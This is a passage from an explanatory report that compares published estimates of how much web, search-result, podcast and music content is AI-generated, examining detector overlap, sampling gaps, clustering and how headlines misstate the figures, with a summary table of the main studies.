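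Dolezal and colleagues used a sample much more like Ahrefs', with one address per site, English text only, and pages that the Internet Archive had recently captured for the first time. They estimated about 35 percent for mid-2025, in the middle of the recounted range. This is some of the best evidence that the studies agree, because Ahrefs used its own detector and Dolezal's team used Pangram. Their definitions still differ, since Dolezal's team judged each page by its longest paragraph.

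### Published articles and ranked articles

Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new articles but only 14 percent of the articles in Google's results for June 2025. Some of that gap exists because Google also ranks articles published before ChatGPT.

Graphite's own figures can be used to estimate what mix of old and new articles would explain the whole gap. From ChatGPT's release to June 2025, AI's share of new articles averaged roughly 35 percent. If Google ignored authorship and ranked new and old articles alike, a 14 percent AI share of ranked articles would mean that 40 percent of them were newer than ChatGPT. Correcting for the detector's errors lowers the 14 percent to about 10 and the 40 percent to 29.

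If much more than 40 percent of the ranked articles were published after ChatGPT's release, AI articles must do worse in search than human articles of the same age. Graphite hasn't reported the publication dates that would show whether this is the case.

A year later, Law reported 17.8 percent for Google's top three positions, but that study used a different detector and covered all kinds of pages, so its figure can't be used to tell whether the gap is narrowing.

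### One company's detectors

The Pew, Visokay and Dolezal teams all used detectors from Pangram, as did researchers who studied newspapers, arXiv papers and the sources that AI search tools cite. These studies could share the same detection errors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used unrelated detectors.

Bestvater and colleagues describe their 35 percent estimate as broadly in line with the 35 percent from Dolezal and colleagues. Pew's team checked its results with a second detector, but that was another Pangram product. The match is also partly a coincidence, because Dolezal's figure covers sites that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers dated pages spanning more than three and a half years.

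If every Pangram product missed the same fifth of AI text, perhaps because software had reworded it to sound human, all the studies would report about four fifths of the true share and still agree with one another. In tests on known AI text, Pangram 4 and Open Pangram often miss the same texts, which suggests that this problem is real.

Detectors from other companies provide a better check. Graphite found similar trends with Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and the recount of Ahrefs' data roughly matches Dolezal's figure. Binoculars, which works on a different principle, is less useful for recent text because it misses many sites written by the newest models. That probably explains why the share of new AI-dominated sites that He and Govindan measured fell after early 2025, while Visokay's estimate rose and Graphite's stayed flat.

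Pangram also gave Visokay's team free use of its commercial detector. The researchers disclose this and say the company did not direct their decisions or review the work before its release.

### What the samples leave out

Common Crawl misses pages inside apps, sites that block its crawler, and most social media posts and pages behind logins. Its operators changed their crawling policy during the study period to combat link spam, so the number of domains in its link graph varies considerably between snapshots. Visokay and colleagues don't expect this to affect their results.

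Pages missing from an archive could make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose an archive omits a fifth of all pages, and 10 percent of the pages it holds contain AI text. The true share would be 8 percent if none of the missing pages contained AI text and 18 percent if half of them did. A larger sample from the same archive wouldn't narrow this range.

Comments and reviews cause a related problem. Most are too short for a detector to assess individually, but a long thread meets the length requirement when treated as a single page. If one commenter in thirty pasted in a chatbot's answer, the detector would still give the whole thread a single label.

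Audio counts have similar gaps. The Podcast Index doesn't list private feeds, and Deezer's figures cover only the music that distributors and artists send to Deezer.

### Many items from one producer

Ten similar pages from one site provide less information than ten from different sites. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance of an estimate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items from each producer and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical ones. Visokay's sample has about 3.6 eligible pages per domain in each snapshot. If ρ were 0.5, the variance would be 2.3 times as large and the sampling margin about 1.5 times as wide.

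Taking one page per site avoids this problem but counts sites instead of pages. The effect on the estimate seems modest. The least-linked tier has 90 percent of all domains, and its AI share was 27.5 percent in August 2026, compared with 23.6 percent for all pages. If large and small sites within a tier have similar AI shares, counting by site would raise the estimate by at most about 4 points.

Clustering matters much more for podcasts, where batches of shows from a few producers probably explain much of the swing in the Podcast Index's April readings.

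### Interests and headlines

Ahrefs published its 74 percent figure shortly before releasing its detector, which the article promotes. However, the recount suggests that Ahrefs' data are broadly in line with academic results, so the company's commercial interest may have affected the choice of headline more than the measurement.

Graphite, which helps companies attract search traffic, has published the detectors' results for the articles it sampled, but without the web addresses. Outsiders can recalculate its percentages but can't check the articles themselves.

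Journalists often leave out what a percentage is a share of when they repeat an estimate. beSpacific's *Study Finds A Third of New Websites are AI-Generated* quotes the news site 404 Media, which reported that a third of websites created since 2022 are AI-generated. Dolezal's 35 percent is the share of sites added in a given month by mid-2025, and it includes AI-assisted text. If the monthly share rose steadily from zero to 35 percent, the average for all sites created over the period would be about half that.

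Pew's two figures are just as easy to confuse. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that everyone was quoting "more than a third", although that figure describes a much smaller part of the internet than the 10 percent does. The same article called the 10 percent a share of "the web", but Pew sampled only English pages that a crawler could reach. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* gave both figures and said which pages each covered.

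The table compares the main estimates. The last column gives the likely direction of error for the population in that row, which may differ greatly from the web or the catalogue as a whole.

| Estimate | Population | Unit | Definition | Instrument | Error correction | Date | Likely bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in Common Crawl | Page | Generated or substantially edited | Open Pangram | None | July 2026 | Slightly low |
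| 35%, Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | Page | Generated or substantially edited | Open Pangram | None | July 2026 | Low |
| 24%, Visokay and colleagues | Common Crawl pages with at least 500 characters, all languages | Page | Generated or edited | Open Pangram and Binoculars | False positives and misses | August 2026 | Either way |
| 35%, Dolezal and colleagues | English sites new to the Internet Archive | Site, judged by one paragraph | Generated or assisted | Pangram v3 | None | Mid-2025 | Either way |
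| 50%, Graphite | Dated English articles | Article | Mostly AI | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero | None | Early 2026 | Low |
| 74%, Law | English pages new to Ahrefs' crawler | Page, one per domain | Any AI text | Ahrefs' detector | None | April 2025 | High |
| 14%, Graphite | Articles in Google's first two pages of results | Article | Mostly AI | Surfer's detector | None | June 2025 | High |
| 18%, Law | Google's top three results | Page | At least half AI | Ahrefs' detector | None | June 2026 | Unknown |
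| 17%, Originality.ai | Google's top 20 results for 500 queries | Page | Score of 0.5 or more | Its own detector | None | September 2025 | Low |
| 21%, He and Govindan | New English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | Site | Mostly AI | Binoculars | None | January to July 2026 | Low |
| 16%, Allaham and Diakopoulos | Pages that AI search tools cite | Page | Likely or highly likely AI | Pangram | None | Published 2026 | Low |
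| 39%, Podcast Index | New podcast feeds over nine days | Show | Possibly AI | Its own tool | None | Spring 2026 | Unknown |
| 44%, Deezer | New uploads to Deezer | Track | Wholly AI | Its own detector | None | April 2026 | Low |
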